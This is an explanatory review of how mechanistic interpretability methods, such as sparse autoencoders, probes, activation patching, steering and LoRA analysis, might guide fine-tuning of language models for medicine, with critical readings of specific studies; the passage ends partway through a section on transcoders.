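# Using mechanistic interpretability to understand and fine-tune language models for medicine and other specialised fields

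## Features, fine-tuning and editing: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network represent and how they produce its output. Much of the early work aimed at understanding for its own sake. More recently, researchers have tried to apply the findings, and one proposed use is adapting a general language model to a specialised field such as medicine.

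Developers normally adapt a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples from the field. This adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model, and the developer mostly learns whether the answers improved, not what changed inside the model. A developer who knew which internal parts represent a medical concept might train only those parts, correct a wrong fact where the model stores it, or adjust the concept while the model is running. Medicine is a good field for testing this idea because many medical tasks have checkable answers and mistakes can hurt people.

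### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and passes a list of 3,584 numbers between them for each token (Prasanth K, 2026, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*). Activations change with the input, whereas the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same.

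Most current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. In the phrase "denies chest pain", for instance, it can carry information from "denies" to the position of "pain", so that later layers treat the pain as absent. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a non-linear function to the result and contributes an output in proportion. Neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds to it (leaving out some rescaling steps):

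new x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total x the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

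Because later layers work from a sum, a researcher can add a vector to the residual stream, or subtract one, and the later layers will process the result as if an earlier layer had produced it. Elhage and colleagues point out that this additive structure also allows one to rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual number in the vector, such as the 200th, to mean anything by itself.

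### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons seem more likely to have a meaning, since the non-linear function applies to each of them separately. Some do match a concept, but many don't. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept a person can name. A model with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out with a simple counting argument. The model can instead give each feature a direction that runs across many neurons and let the directions overlap a little. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this requires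 that only a few features be active on any one input and that the model tolerate some interference when overlapping features occur together.

A team at Anthropic demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature occurred. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. If large models behave the same way, rare diagnoses are among the concepts most likely to share dimensions with unrelated concepts, so it could be hard to edit one without affecting the others.

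A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. Researchers train it on a large collection of activations from one layer of a model whose weights stay fixed. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list of strengths h, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

h = ReLU(xE + b)

x̂ = hD + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one latent, and the matching row of D is that latent's decoder direction. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

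L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, so every latent the network uses increases the penalty. Shu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct activations well without separating any concepts. If the penalty is too large, the SAE loses information.

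In a toy example with invented values, each activation has only two numbers and the SAE has three latents: "heart failure" with direction (0.8, 0.6), "blood thinner" with direction (−0.6, 0.8) and "ankle fracture" with direction (0, −1). A note about a heart-failure patient on a blood thinner produces the activation (1.8, 2.6). The encoder, which here uses the same three directions and no offset, multiplies the activation by each direction. It gets 3.0 for heart failure, 1.0 for the blood thinner and −2.6 for the fracture. ReLU turns the −2.6 into zero, so two named latents now represent an activation whose individual numbers had no meaning of their own. The decoder then computes 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.0 × (−0.6, 0.8), which gives back (1.8, 2.6) exactly.

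The same example shows two problems, shrinkage and interference. With λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.4, all of it penalty. Strengths of 2.95 and 0.95 would reconstruct the activation slightly less well but lower the loss to 0.395, so training pushes the strengths slightly too low. Shu and colleagues describe this as shrinkage bias. Newer designs avoid it, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents and dropping the penalty. Interference appears when a patient has heart failure at strength 3, a broken ankle at strength 2 and no blood thinner. The activation is (2.4, −0.2), and the encoder reads heart failure as 1.8 and the fracture as only 0.2. These readings are too low because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions.

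Real SAEs are much larger. The ones that Prasanth K uses for Gemma-2-9B have 16,384 latents for 3,584 dimensions, and Shu and colleagues report that SAEs of about that size needed 4 billion tokens of text for training. The concepts aren't specified in advance, so researchers name each latent after training, usually by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly or by checking which words its decoder direction makes more likely. The name is a guess about what those passages have in common. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of a model, reports that some latents never activate and that broad ones can absorb narrower ones. For example, a latent for "infection" might absorb cases that a doctor would want under "sepsis".

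### Reading activations and changing them

An SAE finds concepts without labels. Researchers who already know which concept they want can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from the model's activations without changing the model. For example, they could train one on activations from admission notes to predict whether the patient has diabetes.

A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. As Zhang and colleagues put it, "Decodability is not causality". A model that has just processed "58-year-old man" will probably carry the patient's sex in its activations for the rest of the note, even where sex is irrelevant to the answer. In one experiment on patient triage, researchers could identify emergencies from a model's activations but could not use that information to correct the model reliably. A probe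 can also learn the task by itself, especially if it is flexible and has plenty of training data. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what it uses. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component, latent or direction, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value. A researcher could switch off a "drug allergy" latent and see whether the model starts recommending penicillin to an allergic patient.

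Activation patching is a more targeted method, in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with work by Meng and colleagues (2022), who scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model lost the answer "Seattle", then restored the original activations one location at a time. The locations where this brought "Seattle" back were the ones that carried the fact. In the survey's medical example, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) copied a male-associated activation into a model's run on a patient vignette. The "Ms." in the output became "Mr.", and the model's answer on depression risk changed from yes to no.

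Steering uses the same kind of access to change a model's behaviour. It usually adds a direction v to the residual stream x while the model runs, so that x becomes x + sv, where s sets the strength. Often, v is the average activation on prompts that show the wanted behaviour minus the average on prompts that show the opposite. It can also be the decoder direction of an SAE latent. For example, a developer might add an "urgent" direction while a model processes a description of symptoms, to push its advice toward emergency care.

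All of these interventions have flaws. Setting a component to zero can put the model into a state that no real text would produce, and the damage then reflects both that unusual state and the component's role. Patching every component takes a separate run for each, so on large models researchers often screen first with approximations that need less compute. Steering along a direction that partly overlaps with other concepts will change those too. Zhang and colleagues cite recent evidence that some steering methods improve a model's surface behaviour without making it robust, and may even make its safety training easier to bypass with prompts.

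### Fine-tuning, LoRA and weight editing

Steering stops when the developer removes the added vector, but fine-tuning lasts because it changes the weights. The developer gives the model an example, such as a clinical question with a good answer, calculates the probability the model assigned to each token of that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. Over thousands of repetitions, the model's answers become more like the examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, about 9.2 billion of them in Gemma-2-9B.

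LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper and very common alternative. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ turns an input of 3,584 numbers into an output of the same length, it contains about 12.8 million weights. In LoRA, A has r rows and 3,584 columns, and B has 3,584 rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is small. At r = 4, the two matrices together hold 28,672 trainable numbers, about 0.2 per cent of the original. Matrix A reduces the input to four numbers, B expands those four back to full length, and α is a fixed setting that scales the result. The addition can therefore change this matrix's output in only four independent directions. Prasanth K applied LoRA to the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, and the trainable share of the whole model was 0.048 per cent at rank 4 and 0.387 per cent at rank 32.

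LoRA limits how complicated the change can be, but it doesn't by itself find the part of the model that deals with medicine. The developer still has to decide which matrices get an addition, and often uses a default setting. Interpretability might give a reason to choose some layers or neurons over others.

Weight editing changes selected weights directly, without ordinary training, so that the model states a different fact, for instance a new first-line drug after a guideline changes. The editor has to balance producing the new behaviour on the target against keeping the old behaviour everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues write these aims as two terms of one objective. Researchers test the second by asking the model about unrelated facts before and after the edit. The survey cites work by Yu and Ananiadou (2025) in which changing a very small number of neurons substantially damaged a model's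 general command of language.

### The hope for medicine

General models already do well on questions in the style of medical licensing exams, but there are other reasons to adapt them. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences ("pt c/o SOB" means "patient complains of shortness of breath"). A hospital may want output in a fixed form, such as billing codes or radiology reports in its own format. Privacy rules can also lead a hospital to prefer running a small model on its own computers, and small models usually have more to gain from extra training.

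Another familiar complaint is that exam-style tests differ too much from clinical practice. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR AI*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation on real intensive-care cases in which advanced models missed diagnoses, failed to follow guidelines and often could not interpret trends in laboratory results. The reference they give for the evaluation is a paper about user trust, so a reader can't easily check these findings.

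Metzger and colleagues also set out clearly what people hope interpretability will do for medicine. They want clinicians to see which concepts are active inside a model when it makes a recommendation. If a model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure, an SAE might show active latents for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart on the chest X-ray. Latents for a raised NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) and for weak pumping on ultrasound would make the conclusion more meaningful. If the model recommended an unsafe drug, the same analysis might reveal whether it had ignored an allergy in the chart or had picked up a false association in training. Developers could then prevent the error from recurring. Their boldest suggestion is that physicians could turn up latents that represent a guideline, or their own preferences, instead of writing an instruction in the prompt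 and hoping the model follows it.

The article contains no experiments and doesn't discuss fine-tuning. It cautions that an audit of active latents cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. It also acknowledges the labour involved. Two physicians may label a latent that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" differently, one as a heart attack and the other as unstable angina. By the article's estimate, training a single SAE typically takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor.

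The weak point is the step from detecting a concept to changing it. A latent can be active on every heart-failure note and still have little influence on what the model recommends. Even if it has influence, increasing its activation may make the model diagnose heart failure more often without making the diagnoses more accurate. Using the latent to guide fine-tuning also assumes that the parts of the model that carry a concept before training are the right parts to train. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that locating and changing components can improve models in ways that scaling alone will not. But they concede that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a component they have located is the real mechanism.

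### Four questions for every case

The usual measure of whether a concept can be read from a model is AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks cases, and a classifier that ranks well can still raise mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a condition, and that a probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the other 9,900. It raises 1,080 alarms, of which only one in twelve is correct.

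Ablation, patching and steering can test whether a concept causes the model's output, which a probe can't do, however accurate it is. The size of the effect also matters, because an intervention that shifts the probability of a diagnosis by one percentage point will seldom change what a doctor is told.

Researchers need to test on unseen data whether changing the concept improves the task. With 16,384 latents to choose from, about 800 would pass a conventional 5 per cent significance test by chance, so the patients used to pick a latent can't also be used to show that it works. Many medical experiments draw on MIMIC, a family of de-identified datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which includes intensive-care records, clinical notes and, in one branch, chest X-rays with their reports. Approved researchers can use it free of charge, which makes results easier to compare.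 But new patients from MIMIC come from the same hospital, with the same habits of writing, so success on them doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Any improvement also has to be weighed against off-target effects, which are unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. For example, a model could catch more emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, without getting better at triage.

An intervention should be tested to see whether it beats both a simpler method and a random control. The simpler method might be a better prompt, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples, or a classifier that doesn't use the model's internals. A random control repeats the intervention with a randomly chosen component, such as a steering vector of the same length in a random direction, the same number of random neurons, or a different layer. If a random vector corrects as many diagnoses as the one labelled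 "heart failure", the label doesn't explain the improvement, which comes from disturbing the model.

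## Finding medical concepts inside general models

A developer who wants to train only the medical parts of a model has to find them first. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) searched five open models for the layers that handle patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. The models were Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Gemma 3 27B and its medical version MedGemma 27B from Google, Qwen 32B from Alibaba, and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI.

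### Knowledge maps of five models

The researchers combined four techniques. One measures whether related prompts produce similar activations. They ran short prompts such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" and compressed the activations at each layer with UMAP, a method that shortens long vectors while keeping neighbours close together. They then calculated a silhouette score for each prompt:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

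Here a is a prompt's average distance to the others in its group, such as other heart drugs, and b is its average distance to prompts in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Ages form a scale rather than groups, so for them the researchers measured how close the points were to forming a line.

Weight saliency estimates how much a small change to a layer's weights would affect the model's loss on an expected answer. In layer lesioning, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and had GPT-4o score the damage to the answer from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish). For activation patching, they used pairs of prompts, such as one describing a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath (expected answer "angina") and one describing a patient with chest pain and coughing ("pneumonia"). They copied one layer's activations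 at a time from the first run into the second and scored the shift towards "angina" from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery).

To draw the maps, they marked the layers where the silhouette score rose fastest and, for the other techniques, the layers that scored in the top quarter. Llama has 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79, and Marinescu and colleagues report these results for it:

| Knowledge | Layers marked on the map | Layer with the clearest groups (silhouette score) |
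|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | does not apply |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 (0.19) |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 | 58 (0.16) |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 78, grouped by medical specialty (0.19) |
| Doses | 0–40, inconclusive | does not apply |

The claim that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers is based on the layers marked on the map, nearly all of which come before layer 41. The map marks where the score rises fastest, so it doesn't show that the groups are clearest much later, between layers 58 and 78. Even there, the groups are not very clear. A score of 0.19 means that a prompt is only about a fifth closer to its own group than to the next one.

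The top-quarter rule also marks some layers even when all of them score about the same. This matters especially for lesioning, because Llama was one of the models least affected by losing a layer. Some of the patching scores are also hard to interpret. For doses, the best layer in Qwen averaged 7.33, with a spread of 12.29, on a scale where 1 should mean full recovery.

A bigger problem is that the study has no non-medical comparison. All the prompts concern age or medicine, so the marked layers might matter just as much for questions about geography. The prompts also differed between techniques. For age, the saliency prompt was about when someone legally becomes an adult, while the lesioning prompt was about how long people live around the world. Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check the maps against and rely on agreement between the techniques instead.

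The pattern was reversed in Qwen and GPT-OSS, where most of the analyses pointed to the second half of the layers. So even if the Llama map is right, a developer can't use it for another model.

### SAEs trained on medical text

A single layer of Llama 3.3 70B has more than 800 million weights, so a map of layers is coarse. SAEs can pick out individual concepts, but one trained on general text has to spend its latents on everything from computer code to cookery. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE meant for medicine should see only medical text. (Other researchers have kept general SAEs and relabelled the latents on clinical notes.)

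They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. That is about an eightieth of what Shu and colleagues report for general SAEs. They compared the medical SAEs with GemmaScope, Google's collection of general SAEs for the same models. At similar levels of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in the activations. The models also predicted text better when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions than with GemmaScope's.

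This is good evidence that specialising helps when the number of latents is fixed, at least on text like the training text. But 183,000 of the examples came from one set of medical entrance-exam questions, and none were hospital notes. An SAE that handles exam questions well may do worse on clinical shorthand such as "pt c/o SOB" (patient complains of shortness of breath).

O'Neill and colleagues also report that their latents are easier to describe. To test this, they gave GPT-4o mini 40 passages that activated a latent and had it describe the latent. A language model then used the description to predict which passages in a new set would activate the latent. Half of the new passages did, and the rest were a random sample of those that didn't. They scored the predictions using F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) with recall (the share of real activations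 that were predicted). The medical SAE's latent for infectious mononucleosis scored 1.00 and its latent for taste sensations scored 0.94.

A high F1 score doesn't make a latent medically useful. GemmaScope's latent for the word "often" scored 0.98, and its latent for forms of "get" scored 0.99. The published examples differ in subject matter, and the researchers chose which ones to publish. Random passages also make the test easy, because it is much simpler to tell mononucleosis from a question about dental X-rays than from tonsillitis, which is the distinction a doctor would care about. The passages came from the dataset the researchers had used to train their own SAEs, which favours those SAEs over GemmaScope. According to the paper's discussion, the medical latents gave better control in steering experiments, but the paper doesn't report any.

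### Reading diagnoses and drug reactions

Hospital coders assign each stay a diagnosis code for billing, so the notes already have labels. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used these codes as labels instead of relying on a language model's descriptions. They sorted 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters of the ICD-9 coding system, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They ran the summaries through eleven Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

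For each chapter they averaged the latent strengths over the notes inside it, subtracted the average over all other notes, and passed the difference through the SAE's decoder:

v = (h̄_inside − h̄_outside)D

They call the resulting direction v a clinical concept center. They chose latents and directions using half of the notes and tested them on the other half. At the best layer, a single latent could identify a chapter with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe using the whole activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

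The notes included their "Discharge Diagnosis" sections, so the models' input already contained the answer. Still, the latents seem to respond to more than the name of the disease. Of the ten best latents for a chapter, only two or three became active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", although a short label also gives them less text to respond to. Full notes from a neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one in ten of these latents.

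To test whether the models use these directions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model to pick the right chapter from a list and added that chapter's direction at the last token. In four Qwen models, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 7 percentage points, from a baseline of 38 to 58 per cent. Random vectors of the same length raised it less or lowered it. In the Gemma models, the gain was at most 1.9 points, and in MedGemma 4B a random vector did slightly better than the chapter's direction.

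These scores should be treated with some caution because the published prompt pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong codes. For example, it gives "Sense Organs" the codes 390–459, which belong to circulatory disease. If the models were given this prompt, it may have caused some of their errors. The AUROC results don't depend on the prompt.

The researchers also steered three models as the models wrote free-text diagnoses. This produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct chapters per hundred notes, but someone had to supply the correct chapter in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reply that a hospital usually knows which department a system serves, but the hospital could then also name the department in the prompt. On the multiple-choice task, telling the model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. The two tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly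 comparable, but prompting is the obvious method to try first.

In a small blinded study, a surgical resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers to orthopaedic questions. They preferred the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activation in 56 per cent of 194 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. In the quarter of comparisons where the activations differed most, they preferred that answer in 38 of 50.

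A model's activations for a drug's name can also contain information about the drug's adverse reactions. Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, ran drug names through Gemma-2-9B-it and converted the activations into GemmaScope latents. They trained a simple classifier on these latents to predict four reactions, using a reference set of 165 drug–reaction pairs with good evidence of harm and 234 without. On drugs held out from training, the AUROC from layer 9 was 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attack and 0.963 for gastrointestinal bleeding. Asking the model a yes-or-no question did significantly worse for every reaction except liver injury, although the researchers made little effort to improve the question.

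The model evidently holds information about side effects that doesn't always appear in its answers. But the SAE didn't improve accuracy, since small neural networks trained on the raw activations did about as well. It didn't explain much either. Berkowitz and colleagues judged only 46.6 per cent of the classifier's latents to be even loosely related to science, and one of the latents for kidney injury responds to footwear and ankles. They suggest a link through mobility or circulation, but with 131,072 latents and 399 pairs, coincidence seems at least as likely. The classifier may also have learned drug families. Ibuprofen and ketoprofen share both an ending and a risk of stomach bleeding, so a classifier trained on one could predict the other's risk from its name.

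### Same data, different latents

Before basing any training on a latent, it makes sense for a developer to check whether the latent reappears when the SAE is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE to its closest partner in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones). In Pythia 160M, a very small model, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger SAE, they shared 30 per cent.

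Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated to them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses. A medical SAE could therefore contain a clear "sepsis" latent that a second training run would not produce. If an SAE has no such latent, the model may still have the concept.

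The amount of overlap depends on how many latents the SAE can use at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 latents, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, so a developer may not need to train many SAEs to find the unreliable latents.

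Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, which were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, the unstable latents still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently.

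This suggests that broad medical concepts can be mapped more reliably than narrow ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new SAE for one of their models, its chapter directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with the old ones. They agree partly because the decoder is linear, which makes each chapter direction the difference between two average reconstructions. Two SAEs that reconstruct the activations well should therefore roughly agree on it, even if they share few latents. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single latent for a rare disease, which would also seldom be active and so is more likely to be unstable. O'Neill and colleagues cite this instability as a reason to train on narrower text, but they didn't test whether their medical SAEs were more stable.

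### From "found here" to "train here"

Marinescu and colleagues recommend focusing on the layers they identified when fine-tuning these models for medicine. They didn't fine-tune any of the models, so the advice is untested. A fair test would use the same examples to separately train those layers, an equal number of randomly chosen layers, and the whole model with ordinary LoRA, then compare the three resulting models on new medical questions.

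They found that Llama's activations jump between ages 17 and 18, and they suggest smoothing this out by fine-tuning only "those exact layers where age is processed". It is uncertain which layers those are, because their map puts age in layers 0 to 5 but the jump was largest at layer 37.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that the mapped layers are the right ones to train. In their models a diagnosis was about equally easy to read at almost every depth, so readability hardly narrows the choice of layers, but the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the weakest and strongest steering was 28 percentage points at some layers and only 2 at others where the diagnosis was just as readable. The best steering layers were in the second half of the Qwen models but no later than layer 11 in the Gemma models. Earlier work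 on editing facts also found that locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it. None of this proves that the mapped layers are the wrong choice, because steering and fine-tuning change a model in different ways.

Another problem is that a map shows what a model already represents, which may not be what fine-tuning needs to fix. II-Medical-8B, a medical model in the same study, gave the same letter for about 98 per cent of the notes and scored 6.2 per cent, against 5.9 per cent for guessing. Yet its activations separated the right chapter from the wrong ones more clearly than those of any other model tested. The model represented the diagnosis but failed to turn it into an answer, so training it further where the diagnosis is easiest to read could easily miss the fault. Adding the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the right letter, but only to 13.5 per cent.

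## What medical fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers have already fine-tuned many general models for medicine, so researchers can also compare a medical model with the one it came from to see what the training changed. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared three medical models with their originals: Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B with Qwen2.5 7B, and MediPhi with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Instruct. The two Aloe models started from models that only continue text, while MediPhi started from one that already followed instructions.

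### Tuning vectors

For each pair, the researchers calculated a tuning vector, which is the difference between the two sets of weights:

T = θ_tuned − θ_original

T is the medical model's weights minus the original model's weights. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, its entry in T is 0.02. Adding T to the original model gives the medical model, and subtracting T reverses the change.

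The tuning vectors are short compared with the original weight vectors. The cosine similarity between the original and medical weights was 0.9975 for the Llama pair and 0.9998 for the other two pairs. If the overall size of the weights hardly changed, T is about 7 per cent as long as the original weight vector in Llama and 2 per cent as long in the others. Tanwar and colleagues also ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through each model and found that mostly the same feed-forward neurons were active in both models of a pair. Activation patching on the Llama models pointed to similar layers and token positions before and after tuning.

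The researchers conclude that fine-tuning alters only a small part of the model's representational space. Their evidence shows that the change is small, but not that it is confined to one part. Cosine similarity measures how far the weights moved, not how many directions they moved in, so a slight change to every weight could give the same score. Small changes aren't specific to medical fine-tuning either, because the general chat versions of Llama and Qwen were even closer to the originals (cosine similarities of 0.9993 and 0.9999).

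To show that the tuning vectors matter, the researchers subtracted them from the medical models and tested the results. These are the average accuracies on ten medical tests, in per cent:

| Original model | Original | General chat version | Medical version | Medical version minus T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.45 | 69.48 | 72.44 | 25.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.24 | 78.33 | 80.18 | 74.38 |
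| Phi-3.5-Instruct | 78.85 | does not apply | 79.34 | 78.87 |

Tanwar and colleagues describe the Llama result as a 65 per cent drop. But subtracting T should restore the original model, which scored 69.45, and they don't explain why the subtracted model scored 44 points lower. One possible cause is the prompt, since they prompted the subtracted model in the same way as the medical one, and only 55 per cent of its answers were in a valid format.

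The difference between the original and medical columns is a better measure of what medical tuning added. It is 3.0 points for Llama, 4.9 for Qwen and 0.5 for Phi. General chat training alone gave Qwen 3.1 of its 4.9 points. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the general chat version of Llama scored 65.8 and the medical version scored 60.6. These averages are unreliable, because the percentages imply that six of the ten tests had between 11 and 31 questions each.

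### Removing the most active neurons

In a separate experiment, Tanwar and colleagues ranked neurons in the Llama and Qwen models by their average activation on the medical articles, then set the top 1 per cent, the top 5 per cent and finally all of them to zero. Performance on medical tasks fell by an average of 20, 62.6 and 93 per cent respectively. They take this as evidence that a small set of neurons carries important medical information.

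The experiment can't show that these neurons are specific to medicine, because a neuron that is very active on medical articles may be just as active on recipes. The researchers report no control using randomly chosen neurons and no test on non-medical tasks. A model that had lost only its medical knowledge would still guess about a quarter of four-option questions correctly, so a fall of 93 per cent suggests that the models could no longer give usable answers. General damage to the models' language, as in Yu and Ananiadou's work, would explain these results equally well.

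### New directions and old ones

Tanwar and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that gain something new. For each weight matrix, they found the main output directions that the original matrix uses, taking enough of them to reproduce the matrix to within 5 per cent. They then measured how much of the tuning vector lies along those directions:

SSA = ‖UUᵀT‖ / ‖T‖

The columns of U are the main directions, and T is now the change to that one matrix. A score near 1 means tuning mostly strengthened or weakened directions already in use, and a score near 0 means it mostly added new ones.

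In the medical Llama, the attention matrices scored between 0.75 and 0.97. In the feed-forward block, the gate and up matrices, which set how strongly each neuron activates, both scored 0.28. The third matrix, down, turns the neurons' activity into the block's output and scored 0.98. The medical Qwen showed the same pattern. Tanwar and colleagues infer that new medical knowledge enters through the gate and up matrices, while attention mostly adjusts what was already there.

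Part of this contrast comes from the shapes of the matrices. In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up matrices each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so the directions they already use can cover at most 4,096 of the 14,336 available. Even a random change would score no more than about 0.53. The down matrix produces 4,096 numbers and its directions can cover nearly all of them, so a random change would score close to 1. The measured 0.28 is well below 0.53, so there may be a real effect, but the study has no random control to show how large it is. The maths and coding versions of Qwen also show the pattern. Also, a new direction in a matrix isn't necessarily a new fact.

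New directions would make a tuned model harder to inspect with tools built for the original. Prasanth K examined this problem in the LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-9B by subtracting the original model's activations from the adapted model's on the same text. Google's general SAEs for Gemma could not reconstruct these differences. At every layer tested, the error was larger than the difference itself. New SAEs trained on the differences reduced the error by 46 to 86 per cent.

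It is less clear that the adapters use directions of their own. Google trained its SAEs on whole activations, so they would probably do badly on the difference between two activations whatever the adapter had learned. Prasanth K also matched each new latent to the closest one in Google's SAEs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also average about 0.07, so the new latents match the old ones no better than chance. The paper describes 0.071 as slightly above the value expected for random directions, but it uses the expected value for a single random pair, which is about 0. The adapter may use unfamiliar directions, or many of the new latents may have learned nothing useful. The training data were general instructions rather than medical text, and the adapted models gave the same answers as the original on the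 test prompts.

### Transcoders and frozen attention

An SAE breaks an activation into latents but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a feed-forward block. It takes the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output using only a few active latents:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖h‖₁

MLP(x) is the output of the feed-forward block, TC(x) is the output of the transcoder, and the last term is the same penalty that SAEs use. If researchers replace every feed-forward block with a transcoder, they can trace how latents for "fever" and "weight loss" contribute to later latents and then to a diagnosis. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

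Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and a set trained on a general model may not fit its medical version. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step method that needs less compute and test it on Gemma-2-2B.

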